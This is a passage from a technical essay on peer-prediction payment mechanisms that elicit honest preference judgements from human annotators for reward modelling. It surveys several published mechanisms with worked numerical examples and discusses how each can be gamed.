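The robust version also allows only two answers, so a designer could not add "tie" as a third. Zhang and Chen's version for an unknown prior, which they call *knowledge-free* peer prediction, allows more than two. In the first round, everybody reports a signal. In the second, the designer shows Ben Ana's report and asks him to forecast the remaining annotators' reports. Ben's forecast determines part of Ana's payment as well as his own, so she wants it to be accurate. If Ana finds B better and says so, Ben's forecast for Dan will be 0.740 or 0.416, depending on Ben's own signal, which is what Ana would have forecast herself.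 If she lies, his forecast will be 0.796 or 0.740, which she thinks is too high.

Ben therefore does the updating that the designer would have done with a known prior. Different reports by Ana must have a chance of leading some forecaster to different forecasts, even after he takes his own signal into account. Zhang and Chen call this condition *second-order stochastic relevance*. To avoid two rounds, the designer can ask Ben for a forecast for each report Ana might make, but the questionnaire gets long with several answers and several annotators. The method also still requires a common prior, because if Ben starts from different beliefs, Ana may be able to improve his forecast by lying.

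### Forecasts before and after reading

In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes let each annotator hold a private prior. The designer asks each annotator to forecast a peer's choice before and after seeing the item, and infers the annotator's signal from the direction of the change. Ana's forecast that a peer will favour A falls from 0.74 to 0.615, so the designer records B. Carla's rises from 0.416 to 0.615, so the designer records A. Because their final forecasts are identical, the designer could not distinguish their signals without the earlier ones.

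The designer scores both of Ana's forecasts against the signal inferred for Ben, using a proper scoring rule. The signal inferred for Ana doesn't affect her own payment, so she has no reason to distort either forecast. She also doesn't need to know Ben's prior, because if he is honest, his forecast moves in the direction of his signal wherever it started. Honesty is therefore a best reply to honesty for every combination of private priors. This is stronger than the usual Bayes-Nash guarantee but weaker than dominance, since Ana must still expect Ben to be honest.

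Ana has to give the early forecast before the reading. If the designer asked for everything at the end, she could report the opposite signal along with an invented prior that leads to the same final belief. Witkowski and Parkes show that she would earn exactly as much as she would by reporting honestly.

A variant asks for a forecast before reading and only a signal afterwards. The designer picks a number δ and scores a single blended forecast against a peer's report with the quadratic rule:

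(1 − 2δ) × early forecast + 2δ × report,

where the report counts as 1 for A and 0 for B. With δ = 0.1, Ana's early forecast of 0.74 becomes 0.792 if she says A and 0.592 if she says B. If she finds A better, her belief of 0.784 is closer to the first, and if she finds B better, her belief of 0.615 is closer to the second. The same δ keeps annotators honest in Carla's pool and in the 50/50 pool.

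But δ must not exceed the gap between the beliefs that the two signals produce. That gap is 0.17 in the 0.9 pool but only 0.02 at a prior of 0.99. With a prior of 0.99 and a δ of 0.1, an annotator who had forecast honestly would do best to report A after either signal. A smaller δ is safer but weakens the incentive. In the 0.9 pool, on a scale where the highest payment is 1, someone who finds B better gains 0.03 from honesty when δ is 0.1 and only 0.005 when it is 0.01. So the designer doesn't need to know any annotator's prior, but does need to know the smallest change a reading could make to any annotator's belief. The mechanism with two forecasts doesn't need this information.

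Witkowski and Parkes had online shopping in mind, where a website can ask a customer for a forecast when they order a camera and for a verdict a few days after it arrives. When annotators compare responses, they would see the prompt, forecast which response a colleague will prefer, and only then see the responses. The interface has to enforce this order, so the method can't be used to pay for opinions that annotators already hold, including those of users who have read both responses in a chat. The forecast also carries little information if the designer shuffles the responses and hides which model wrote each, because an annotator can then say little more than 50%. Witkowski and Parkes suspect that in that case the forecast may be unnecessary for a choice between two items.

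The designer can also infer the wrong signal from a change in forecast. If Ana prefers B but notices formatting in A that sways her colleagues, she raises her forecast that a colleague will choose A, and the designer records A as her signal. Witkowski and Parkes exclude this case by assuming that finding A better always makes an annotator think a peer is more likely to agree.

### Letting other comparisons set the baseline

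Forecasts take time, and some annotators will find them hard to make. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a rule that uses only signals but requires annotators to judge several comparisons. Ana earns 1 if her report on one comparison matches Ben's report on it, and loses 1 if it matches his report on a different comparison. The scheme from *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* works the same way, deducting for matches with a peer's previous report.

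If Ana finds B better in the 0.9 pool, she thinks there is a 38.5% chance that Ben also says B. On another comparison, he says B with 26% probability. Honestly reporting B therefore earns her 0.385 − 0.26 = +0.125 on average, while falsely reporting A earns her 0.615 − 0.74 = −0.125. The designer doesn't have to put a prior into the rule, because Ben's reports on other comparisons show how often he says B in general.

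The same rule works in the pools that defeated the fixed payments:

| Prior that A is better | Honest report of A earns | Honest report of B earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.04 | +0.125 |
| 0.5 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| 0.36 (Carla's pool) | +0.20 | +0.14 |

An annotator who lies always loses the amount that honesty would have earned, and one who ignores the responses earns zero on average. Ana and Carla now face different incentives, because they expect different reports from a peer on other comparisons. The payment rule also adapts when a weaker model improves between batches, since each batch supplies its own baseline.

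This rule assumes that annotators with the same signal tend to go together. Suppose Ana likes short answers and Ben likes long ones, so that when she finds A better he usually finds B better. Honesty would then lose money. Correlated Agreement, a generalization that Shnayder and colleagues published in 2016, handles such cases. As Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, describe it, the designer first works out which pairs of signals occur together more often than chance would predict. In the 0.9 pool:

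| | Ben finds A better | Ben finds B better |
|---|---|---|
| Ana finds A better | 0.58 − 0.74 × 0.74 = +0.032 | 0.16 − 0.74 × 0.26 = −0.032 |
| Ana finds B better | 0.16 − 0.26 × 0.74 = −0.032 | 0.10 − 0.26 × 0.26 = +0.032 |

The designer counts pairs with a plus sign as agreement and then proceeds as Dasgupta and Ghosh do. Here only matching reports have a plus, so the two rules are the same. If annotators had opposite tastes, the signs would flip, and the designer would pay for mismatches. With graded answers, "A is slightly better" from Ana might often occur with "A is much better" from Ben, and that pair would also count as agreement.

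So the designer has to know the signs of the numbers in this table, or estimate them accurately from reports, but doesn't need to know their sizes. Because the mechanism ignores the sizes, Ana earns the same for "slightly better" and "much better" if they have the same signs throughout, and she has no reason to distinguish them.

### Four comparisons are enough, and three are not

Yuqing Kong's determinant mechanism does not need the signs. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) describes it and examines how many comparisons any mechanism of its type needs. The mechanism pays both annotators, on average, in proportion to the square of the determinant of a two-by-two table, which holds the probabilities of the four possible pairs of reports. The determinant is the product of the two agreeing entries minus the product of the two disagreeing ones. In the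 0.9 pool, it is 0.58 × 0.10 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0324. It is zero if the two annotators' reports are unrelated.

Suppose Ana says A on half the comparisons where she finds B better. The entries in her A row rise to 0.66 and 0.21, those in her B row fall to 0.08 and 0.05, and the determinant halves to 0.0162. Her average payment falls to a quarter. In general, any strategy Ana uses to turn her signals into reports multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1. Only full honesty gives 1, and only a complete swap of the labels gives −1. This holds for any original table and any way Ben turns his signals into reports, provided he does it the same way throughout, so no strategy earns Ana more than honesty, whether or not she believes Ben is honest.

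The designer cannot see the probabilities and has to estimate the determinant from reports. Squaring an estimate based on a few reports would give too high a figure on average, because chance errors in either direction become positive when squared. Kong instead splits the comparisons into two halves, calculates a determinant from the counts in each, and multiplies the two.

With four comparisons, there are two in each half. The determinant of a half is 1 if Ana and Ben agree on A once and on B once, −1 if they disagree once in each direction, and 0 otherwise. In the 0.9 pool, the product of the two determinants averages 0.0042, but it is zero 97% of the time. If reading costs an annotator three cents per comparison, or twelve cents per batch, the designer would have to set the unit of payment at about $29 for the average payment to cover this. Ana would win $29 about once in 60 batches and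 owe $29 about once in 80. Larger batches and a less lopsided pool both make the payments steadier. With a 50/50 prior, the unit falls to about $3.70.

Aznag and colleagues ask whether any payment could work with fewer comparisons. They consider payments whose average depends only on the table of probabilities, is zero when the reports are unrelated, and never rises when an annotator distorts their reports. They prove that if the number of comparisons is fixed at three or fewer, the only such payment averages zero for everyone, however many possible answers there are. With two possible answers and four or five comparisons, Kong's payment is the only one, apart from changes of scale. With six or more comparisons, there are others.

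The proof starts from the fact that any average a designer can estimate without bias from k comparisons is a polynomial of degree at most k in the table's entries. In the two-answer case, a nonzero polynomial that is never negative, and is zero whenever the reports are unrelated, must be divisible by the square of the table's determinant. That square has degree four, so the designer needs at least four comparisons.

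Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule uses only two comparisons at a time because it pays for the determinant rather than its square. Its average payment is twice the determinant, or 0.065 in the 0.9 pool, and turns negative if the annotators' signals tend to disagree. The rule therefore suits a designer who can assume that the signals tend to agree. Otherwise, the designer has to pay for the square, which requires four comparisons.

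Aznag and colleagues also improve on Kong's estimate. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on A twice and on B twice. Under Kong's split, they earn 1 if each half contains one of each, and nothing if both agreements on A fall in the same half. If the payment is averaged over every possible split, they earn two thirds whatever the order of the comparisons. Aznag and colleagues prove that this averaging gives the lowest possible variance for a fixed number of comparisons. They also construct a different payment, based on the quadratic scoring rule, that needs fewer than three comparisons on average, but the number is random, so some annotators would have to do more.

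### Annotators who dislike risk

A mechanism that pays nothing 97% of the time and occasionally charges $29 makes honesty the best choice on average, but many people would refuse to work under it. Annotators may also care about something other than their average pay, for example if a platform gives a bonus only to those whose scores pass a threshold.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger guarantee, which they call *stochastically dominant* truthfulness. For every score threshold, an honest annotator must be at least as likely to reach it as one who uses any other strategy. If the other annotators are honest, an annotator who prefers higher scores then does best by being honest too, however much they dislike risk.

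They report that no existing mechanism meets this standard without strong assumptions. For example, Correlated Agreement can be run with two comparisons, each serving once as the baseline for the other. In the 0.9 pool, an honest annotator then has a 5% chance of the worst possible score, −1, which happens if she and her peer disagree once in each direction. An annotator who always says A can never score −1, so someone sufficiently afraid of that score would always say A.

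Miller and colleagues had already suggested converting the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this remedy satisfies the stronger standard. But winning the prize is a crude signal of effort. Zhang and colleagues define a score's *sensitivity* as how much its average rises with an annotator's effort, relative to how much the score varies by chance. If the score is the share of 100 comparisons on which two annotators agree, replacing it with a single lottery cuts sensitivity by a factor of ten. Splitting the comparisons into K groups, each with its own lottery, then raises it by a factor of √K.

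Zhang and colleagues also offer a new mechanism, *enforced agreement*, which avoids lotteries. The designer decides in advance how many reports of each answer to count. Suppose Ana judges 100 comparisons, honestly reports A on 74 of them, and the designer has fixed the count at 50 for each answer. To score her, the designer flips 24 of her A reports, chosen at random, and then awards one point for each match with Ben. She expects about 54 points. If she reports A every time, the designer flips 50 and she expects 50 points, so over-reporting the favourite no longer helps. With two answers, Zhang and colleagues prove that any fixed count meets the stronger standard, as long as a peer is more likely to find an answer better when the annotator does.

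In a simulation, 50 annotators had signals that were related in the same way as real labels in a dataset about which chemical compounds are suitable to synthesize. Enforced agreement with a threshold bonus elicited a given level of effort at the lowest total cost of any mechanism tested. The threshold bonus's advantage over payments proportional to the score grew with the effort required. In a separate test, a count split evenly between the answers, which needs no prior, was usually more sensitive than a lottery version of the Peer Truth Serum, which needs one. The simulated annotators followed the theory exactly in responding to payments, so the results compare the mechanisms but don't show how people would behave.

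With more than two answers, enforced agreement loses the stronger guarantee. It can still make honesty best on average, but only if the designer knows how the signals are related or estimates it well.

### When the comparisons are not alike

All the multi-task mechanisms assume that the comparisons come from one distribution, so that annotators cannot tell one comparison from another before reading the responses. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half ask for small talk. Annotators give A a 0.9 chance of being better on the code prompts and B the same chance on the small talk prompts. Ben reports honestly, while Ana looks only at the prompt and says A for code and B for small talk.

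Ana always picks the favourite without reading the responses, and she matches Ben on 74% of comparisons because he finds the favourite better that often. Across different comparisons she matches him 50% of the time, because half of them are of the other type. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule therefore pays her 0.24 on average. An honest annotator matches Ben on 68% of comparisons and also matches him 50% of the time across different comparisons, so she earns only 0.18. Kong's mechanism also rewards the shortcut more than honesty, since the determinant is 0.12 for the shortcut and 0.09 for honesty.

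The designer can fix this by taking the baseline from comparisons of the same type. The shortcut then earns nothing, and honesty earns 0.065. But the designer has to identify every feature that lets annotators guess before reading, including topic, language and a model's recognizable style. Using finer types also leaves fewer comparisons in each type, and two annotators must share several of those comparisons.

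A second assumption is that each annotator treats every comparison in the same way. Aznag and colleagues build this into their model as a strategy fixed across tasks, but people get tired. Suppose Ben reads carefully for the first half of a batch and says A for the rest, and Ana knows this. Over the whole batch he says A 87% of the time. In the first half he says A less often than that, even on comparisons where Ana finds A better, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays her most if she always says B. In the second half it pays her most if she always says A. Her reports then contain no information about the responses. If the designer instead draws the baseline from reports Ben made at about the same time as the one being scored, honest reporting again pays Ana most in the first half. In the second half, nothing she does affects her average payment, because Ben always says A.

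Every mechanism here is vulnerable to the label swap that Kong and Schoenebeck described. With Kong's mechanism, an annotator can even do it alone. If Ana reports the opposite of every signal, the determinant changes from 0.0324 to −0.0324, but its square stays the same. Aznag and colleagues prove that, with two possible answers, every payment rule that meets their conditions pays the same for a full swap as for honesty. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays Ana less if she swaps alone, because it is based on the assumption that signals tend to agree, but it pays a group that swaps together the same as an honest group.

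A full swap would teach a reward model to prefer the worse response, but golden questions detect it easily, because an annotator who is normally right 80% of the time would get about 80% of them wrong. It is harder to detect annotators who all choose the longer response. If A is the longer response half the time, their answers match on every shared comparison and on half of the pairs of different comparisons. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule then pays them 0.5 each, compared with 0.065 for honest reading in the 0.9 pool, and Kong's mechanism pays them about 60 times as much as it pays for honesty. Golden questions will expose them only if the designer has included enough cases in which the longer response is worse.

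## Are comparisons between responses easier to elicit honestly?

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C. If annotators tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C as well, so the three comparisons are related. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, point out that this violates an assumption of the multi-task rules, that comparisons are independent draws from the same distribution. But the same relationship lets a designer predict one comparison from two others, and they base a payment on that prediction.

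### Checking one comparison against two others

Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Dan compares C with A. Ben's and Dan's answers sometimes form a chain that ranks A against B. For example, if Dan prefers A to C and Ben prefers C to B, the chain implies that A is better than B. Ana earns 2 if her answer agrees with the chain and loses 2 if it contradicts the chain. If Ben and Dan both choose C, or both reject it, there is no chain and she earns nothing.

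Chen and colleagues call this the *bonus-penalty payment*. Write the three pairs as (A, B), (C, B) and (C, A), and let each report be +1 for the first response in its pair and −1 for the second. Ana's payment is then

(Ana's report × Ben's report) − (Ana's report × Dan's report).

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is the same formula at half the scale, except that it uses Ben's report on an unrelated comparison instead of Dan's report. With Dan's report, each annotator has to judge only one pair.

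The guarantee requires *strong stochastic transitivity*. If annotators choose A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, they must choose A over C more often than they choose A over B or B over C. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this whenever the scores differ. If A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 1, annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. Chen and colleagues also assume that, before reading, annotators think the two responses in any pair are equally likely to win.

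To see why annotators do better by being honest, suppose all six possible orders of the three responses are equally likely beforehand. Annotators pick the better response 80% of the time if the two are neighbours in the true order, and 91% of the time if they are the best and the worst. If Ana finds A better than B, she can infer that A is probably near the top and B near the bottom. She therefore thinks there is a 61% chance that Ben will prefer C to B, and the same chance that Dan will prefer A to C.

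| What Ben and Dan report | Chance | Ana's pay for saying A | Ana's pay for saying B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats C, and C beats B | 30% | +2 | −2 |
| B beats C, and C beats A | 9% | −2 | +2 |
| Both choose C, or both reject it | 61% | 0 | 0 |

On average, an honest report earns 0.42, a false one loses 0.42, and a random click earns zero. If reading the responses takes effort worth three cents, the bonus and the penalty must each be at least about 14 cents for reading to be worthwhile.

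Ana loses money exactly when the three reports form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In this example, an honest report completes a cycle 9% of the time and a false one 30%. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if the others are honest, misreporting can only make the three reports less likely to be consistent with one another.

Chen and colleagues also prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium in which everybody uses the same strategy pays more. Of these, only the label swap pays as much. Annotators who always choose the first response earn zero on average. Equilibria in which annotators use different strategies might pay more, but Chen and colleagues think they are unlikely because they would require complex coordination.

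The proof assumes only that, whatever Ana finds, Ben's report is more likely than Dan's to match hers. Chen and colleagues call this *uniform dominance*. They show that the bonus-penalty payment is the only one that strictly rewards honesty in every case where uniform dominance holds, apart from versions that rescale it or add an amount Ana's report cannot affect. The designer must also ensure that, for every pair of responses annotators compare, they compare some third response with both. This requires no extra comparisons if the designer already collects all three pairs. In the worst case, it multiplies the number of comparisons by six.

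Ordinary transitivity is too weak to guarantee that honest annotators earn more than dishonest ones. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, annotators choose the better of two responses that are adjacent in the ranking 90% of the time, but choose the best over the worst only 60% of the time. That could happen if adjacent responses are near copies in which one flaw stands out, while the best and the worst are too different to compare easily. The better response still wins each comparison more than half the time, so ordinary transitivity holds, but honest annotators lose 0.21 on average and dishonest ones gain 0.21.

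### Tests on sushi rankings and music listening

Chen and colleagues tested the payment on a dataset in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They selected 249 women aged 30 to 49, mostly raised in two areas of Japan, to limit differences in taste. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other people at random, read the three comparisons off the rankings, and calculated her payment. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the payments.

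With the real rankings, the average payment was 0.137, and 76% of the women came out ahead. When the researchers replaced everyone's answers with coin flips, only about half did. A woman also did worse by answering at random than by giving her real ranking when the others gave theirs. The selection mattered little. Among all 5,000 people in the dataset, the average was 0.138 and 78.5% came out ahead. Across six narrower groups, the share ranged from 70% to 84%.

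Strong transitivity held for only 69% of the possible trios of sushi in the selected group, although the weaker kind held for all of them. The payment can therefore favour honesty on average even when strong transitivity often fails. But these people ranked the sushi before the payment rule existed, so it could not have influenced them. The tests also compare their rankings only with random answers, not with the lies a strategic annotator would choose.

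A second test used 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm. Because friends tend to share tastes, the payment rewards a user for matching a friend's report about whether they listen to an artist, and deducts for matching a non-friend's. For Lady Gaga, whom 32% of the users listened to, the average payment was 0.37 and 76% of users received a positive payment. For the Beatles, the average was 0.137 and the share was 68.5%. The payment did worse for less popular artists, because a listener whose friends don't listen to the artist has no friend's report to match. The theory has a further limit, because two people who aren't friends but have many friends in common may agree more often than two friends do, and the payment then rewards the wrong report.

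### Paying for agreement between rankings

If annotators rank several responses at once, the designer can use a simpler payment. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) split each ranking into pairs. An annotator gains a point for each pair that she and a peer order the same way, and loses a point for each pair they order differently. The number of pairs on which two rankings differ is their *Kendall tau distance*, so with three responses the score is 3 minus twice that distance.

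For a single pair, this is just a bonus for agreement, and such a bonus led Ana to hide her signal in the 0.9 pool. Chen and colleagues rule out such pools with three conditions. The first is that the responses are *exchangeable*, meaning that before anyone reads them, swapping their labels doesn't change how likely any assignment of qualities is. The second, *neutrality*, is that an annotator's errors depend on how good the responses are, not on their labels.

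The third condition is *stochastic order consistency*. It requires that, if A is truly better than B, any full set of impressions in which A looks better is more likely than the same set with the impressions of A and B swapped. Several standard ranking models meet this condition, including those with the Gumbel noise behind Bradley-Terry. Models with occasional huge errors may not, even if they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. An impression that favours A could then be evidence for B. Chen and colleagues show that whenever the condition fails, there is a case in which no fixed score of this general type keeps an annotator honest.

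Under the three conditions, an annotator who prefers A to B always expects that a peer will probably agree, however detailed her impressions are. Annotators also have no reason to shift their cut-offs towards a more common answer, because an annotator who finds A and B equally good expects her peers to split evenly.

Take the same three responses and the same error rates as before, and suppose Ana finds A best and C worst. She thinks a peer will agree with her about each pair of neighbours 69% of the time, and about A and C 82% of the time. Her honest ranking earns 1.41 points on average, against 0.63 if she swaps A and B, zero for a random ranking, and −1.41 if she reverses everything. The advantage holds at every threshold:

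| Score against one peer | Chance with the honest ranking | Chance if she swaps A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 20% |
| At least 1 | 82% | 69% |
| At least −1 | 97% | 93% |

Chen and colleagues prove that when the peers are honest, ranking honestly gives an annotator the best chance of reaching any given score, which meets the stochastic-dominance standard of Zhang and colleagues. Their proof corrects a false ranking by repeatedly swapping two neighbouring responses that are in the wrong order. Each swap changes only one comparison, and the peers are more likely to agree with the corrected order than with the false one, so each swap improves the chance of reaching any given score.

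The payments are also fairly steady. If ranking three responses takes effort worth nine cents, a point must be worth about 6.4 cents, so an annotator can lose at most about 19 cents against one peer. Kong's determinant mechanism needed much higher stakes.

Annotators may differ in reliability, and the designer doesn't need to know who is reliable. A careless peer brings Ana's expected score closer to zero, but lying still doesn't raise it as long as his ranking is more likely to match the true order than to reverse it. *Carrot and Stick* assumes in its proof that annotators are equally reliable.

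Differing reliability does cause trouble if annotators see different responses and the designer adds up scores over several peers. Suppose one accurate peer compared A with B, another compared A with C, and a third compared B with C almost at random. Ana thinks there is a 4.8% chance that A is really the worst, in which case her honest ranking contradicts both accurate peers. If she swaps A and B, she contradicts both only if the true order is C, A, B, which she thinks has a 3.8% chance. An annotator determined to avoid the lowest score would therefore swap them. Chen and colleagues restore the guarantee by scoring each annotator against one randomly chosen peer.

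Their results also cover coarser reports, such as sorting responses into tiers or naming only the best few. If each annotator picks the best of four responses, an annotator earns 3 for matching a peer's choice and loses 1 otherwise, so a random pick earns zero on average.

Everyone could still submit the same fixed ranking, A then B then C, and collect the full 3 points from every peer. This only works if annotators know which response is A, so Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses separately for each annotator. If annotators can then tell the responses apart only by quality, honest ranking earns more than any other set of strategies, except for everyone reversing their ranking, which earns the same.

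Chen and colleagues simulated 25 annotators ranking 30 items, 600 times under each of two standard models. Honest rankings earned more than random ones at every threshold. They also earned more than partly shuffled, fixed and reversed rankings, though the partly shuffled ones came closest. On the sushi data, with 25 people drawn at a time, the real rankings generally earned more, but not at every threshold. The average payment fell as the researchers made up to 45 random swaps of neighbouring items in one person's ranking.

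They also measured how sharply the average payment falls as an annotator gets noisier, relative to how much payments vary by chance. As the number of items grew, the Kendall tau score did better on this measure than all six alternatives tested on one model and both alternatives tested on the other. One of the alternatives was the bonus-penalty payment, in a version that treated pairs as unrelated tasks. The three-response design depends on pairs being related, so the comparison provides little evidence about it.

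Neither of these mechanisms models annotators' effort in detail. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose a model in which annotators choose how hard to work and whether to be truthful, with assumptions that mirror those of reward modelling. They define three properties a mechanism should have: Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility and Effort Competitiveness. Judging by their names, these concern ruling out equilibria in which nobody reads the responses, making honesty an equilibrium up to some margin, and rewarding effort. They "hope to prove" that their framework, *Acyclic Peer Agreement*, has all three. The abstract reports no proof, and no later version with one appears to be public, so designers cannot yet rely on the framework having these properties.

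### Symmetry in place of a prior

The designer can use the bonus-penalty payment or the Kendall tau score without specifying a prior, but both require the annotators' prior to be symmetrical. The designer can do a lot to make it symmetrical by hiding the models' names and shuffling the positions of the responses. This turns the 0.9 pool into the 50/50 pool, where a plain bonus for agreement keeps annotators honest.

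The designer should shuffle the order of the responses separately for each annotator. *Mechanism design for AI systems*, citing 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues, reports that language models judging responses tend to pick the one they see first, the longer one, and text from their own model family. If every annotator sees the same order, a habit of choosing the first response looks like agreement, whereas with separate shuffles it only adds noise.

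Shuffling the responses doesn't hide their lengths. Suppose B is the longest response and A the shortest, and before reading, everybody gives a 90% chance that quality follows length exactly, with the other five orders equally likely. Ana reads carefully and finds A better than B. She still expects Ben to choose B over C and Dan to choose C over A, which together imply that B is better than A and contradict her judgment. Under the bonus-penalty payment, an honest report loses 0.48 on average and a false one earns 0.48. Honesty is her best choice only if the initial probability that quality follows length is below about 73%.

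The Kendall tau score has a similar limit. For a single pair judged by annotators who are right 80% of the time, it still rewards honest answers when a visible feature predicts the winner up to 80% of the time. These margins make the symmetry assumption less fragile than it looks, but a designer who relies on them must know roughly how strong annotators' expectations are, which again means knowing something about the prior.

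Annotators can also rank responses by length without reading them. If they all do, they earn 3 points from each peer under the Kendall tau score, compared with 1.41 for honesty. Under the bonus-penalty payment, they earn an average of 0.67, compared with 0.42 for honesty, because rankings by length never form a cycle. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* acknowledges this weakness, giving the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions. Its guarantee against coordination excludes such cases by assumption.

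Rephrasing the responses to a similar length and style would remove the cue, but it would also change what annotators are judging. If users care about brevity or formatting, the reward model can't learn that from responses that all look alike. The designer could instead pair only responses that already have similar lengths, but would then never learn how annotators trade length against content. The designer could also return to a multi-task rule and take the baseline from comparisons with a similar gap in length.

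### When annotators differ in taste

The Kendall tau mechanism allows some annotators to be noisier than others, but it assumes that they are all trying to identify the same true order. In a 2025 talk, *The Limits of Preferences*, Pyatkin argued that annotators often disagree because they hold different viewpoints. When they do, both mechanisms can penalize annotators for answering honestly.

Suppose 70% of annotators like detailed responses and 30% like brief ones, and the two groups rank any three responses in opposite orders. Ana likes brief responses and knows she is in the minority. Under the bonus-penalty payment, she loses 0.17 on average by being honest and earns 0.17 by reversing her answers. Under the Kendall tau score, she loses 0.56 points per peer by ranking the three responses honestly, and again does best by reversing her ranking. The designer would then see what looks like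 broad agreement in favour of detail.

This result depends on Ana knowing which group she belongs to. An annotator who didn't know would still expect to earn 0.07 from an honest report under the bonus-penalty payment, because her taste would be evidence of the majority's. But people who like short answers often know that others don't.

Chen, Feng and Yu accept that their assumption may fail for polarized questions such as political opinions. They think it is reasonable for items whose ranking people widely agree on, and give the quality of language model outputs as an example. That seems right for whether a proof is correct or a program runs, but less so for tone, humour or how readily a model should refuse a request. In the sushi data, about a quarter of people did not come out ahead with their real rankings. Some were unlucky in the 100 draws. But reversing a ranking reverses the sign of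 every payment, so anyone with unusual enough taste would have earned more by submitting their ranking in reverse.

Differences in taste don't undermine these incentives as long as each annotator, after forming a view, still expects a random peer to agree more often than not. Where that fails, the designer can compare annotators with like-minded peers, as the Last.fm version does with friends. Few annotation platforms have data on friendships, so they would have to group people by their past answers, and an annotator who understood this could shape those answers to join a better-paid group. Another option is Correlated Agreement, which can pay for mismatches. Either remedy would keep the reports honest, but it would not settle whether a single score can represent groups with different tastes.

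## Can the payment rule learn annotators' beliefs while keeping them honest?

Over a long project, a designer could try to learn how annotators' signals are related and adjust the payments to fit. But as Witkowski and Parkes objected, estimates from past reports are reliable only if those reports were honest. This problem is easier to avoid in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Honest bidding is best there whatever minimum price the seller sets, so the seller can experiment with that price and still collect honest bids.

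In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) propose the *Distributionally Robust Adaptive Mechanism* (DRAM) as a way round the problem. The designer begins with comparisons whose correct answers are known, then uses payments with enough slack to keep annotators honest despite errors in the estimates of their beliefs.

### The cheapest payments that keep annotators honest

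Suppose the designer pays Ana by comparing her report with Ben's. With two possible answers, there are four pairs of reports, and the designer has to choose a payment for each. If the designer knows how the signals are related, this is a linear program, meaning that both the quantity to minimize and the constraints are weighted sums of the payments. The designer minimizes Ana's average payment when both annotators are honest, subject to three constraints:

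- After either signal, an honest report earns at least c on average, where c is the cost of reading.
- After either signal, a false report earns at most c.
- An annotator who doesn't read earns at most zero, whatever she reports.

In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2014) had already used computers to search for the cheapest payments that keep reports honest, assuming a common prior that the designer knows. Han and colleagues prove that the cheapest solution to their own program costs exactly c per report if the table of conditional beliefs is an invertible matrix. With two answers, the matrix is invertible as long as Ana's two signals lead her to different forecasts of Ben's report.

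Their example is about labelling images as cats or tigers, but it works equally well for comparisons. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be better, both annotators are right 90% of the time, and reading costs an annotator ten cents. Honest reports match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A designer who pays a dollar for a match and deducts a dollar for a mismatch pays 64 cents per report on average. The cheapest rule pays and deducts 5/32 of a dollar instead, about 15.6 cents. An honest report then earns (0.82 − 0.18) × 5/32 = 0.1 dollars on average, exactly the cost of reading. On average, a false report loses ten cents and a random click earns nothing.

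This rule leaves no margin for lower accuracy. If both annotators' accuracy falls to 80%, their honest reports match only 68% of the time and earn 0.36 × 5/32 = 9/160 of a dollar, or about 5.6 cents. Reading then costs more than it earns, while clicking at random still breaks even. Under the one-dollar rule, reading would earn 36 cents and remain worthwhile down to an accuracy of about 66%. Han and colleagues compare the extra payment to insurance.

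### Building in a safety margin

To decide how large a safety margin to build in, Han and colleagues adapt an idea from *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024), which studies payments for people who verify computations on a blockchain. The designer tightens every constraint by a margin δ. Honest reports must earn at least c + δ on average, false ones at most c − δ, and reports made without reading at most −δ. Among the rules that satisfy these constraints, the designer picks the one with the smallest maximum payment or deduction, κ.

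Han and colleagues prove that such a rule still satisfies the original constraints if the true probabilities of Ben's report lie within a total variation distance of δ/(2κ) of the assumed ones. This bound must hold for Ana's beliefs both before she reads and after each signal. The distributions that meet it form the ambiguity set, whose radius is δ/(2κ).

The proof uses the worst case, in which a probability of η moves from an outcome that pays κ to one that deducts κ. This lowers Ana's average payment by 2κη, which is no more than the margin as long as η is at most δ/(2κ).

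Han and colleagues don't calculate a margin for their example, but it takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose the designer pays 73 cents for a match and deducts $1.27 for a mismatch. If annotators are 90% accurate:

- An honest report earns 0.82 × 0.73 − 0.18 × 1.27 = 0.37, which is 0.27 more than the cost of reading.
- A false report earns 0.18 × 0.73 − 0.82 × 1.27 = −0.91.
- A report made without reading earns 0.5 × 0.73 − 0.5 × 1.27 = −0.27.

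The margin δ is therefore 0.27, κ is 1.27, and the radius is 0.27/2.54 = 0.106. If accuracy falls to 85%, honest reports match with probability 0.745. This is 0.075 below the assumed 0.82, which is within the radius, so the theorem still applies, and reading still earns 22 cents. If accuracy falls to 80%, the gap grows to 0.14 and the theorem no longer applies. Reading then earns nine cents, one cent less than it costs. An annotator who had to answer would still do better to read than to click without reading, but she would prefer to decline the work.

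The theorem is conservative because its bound allows for a shift in probability that turns a gain of $1.27 into a loss of $1.27, but the largest gain here is 73 cents. It covers accuracy down to 82.7%, although reading remains worthwhile down to 80.4%.

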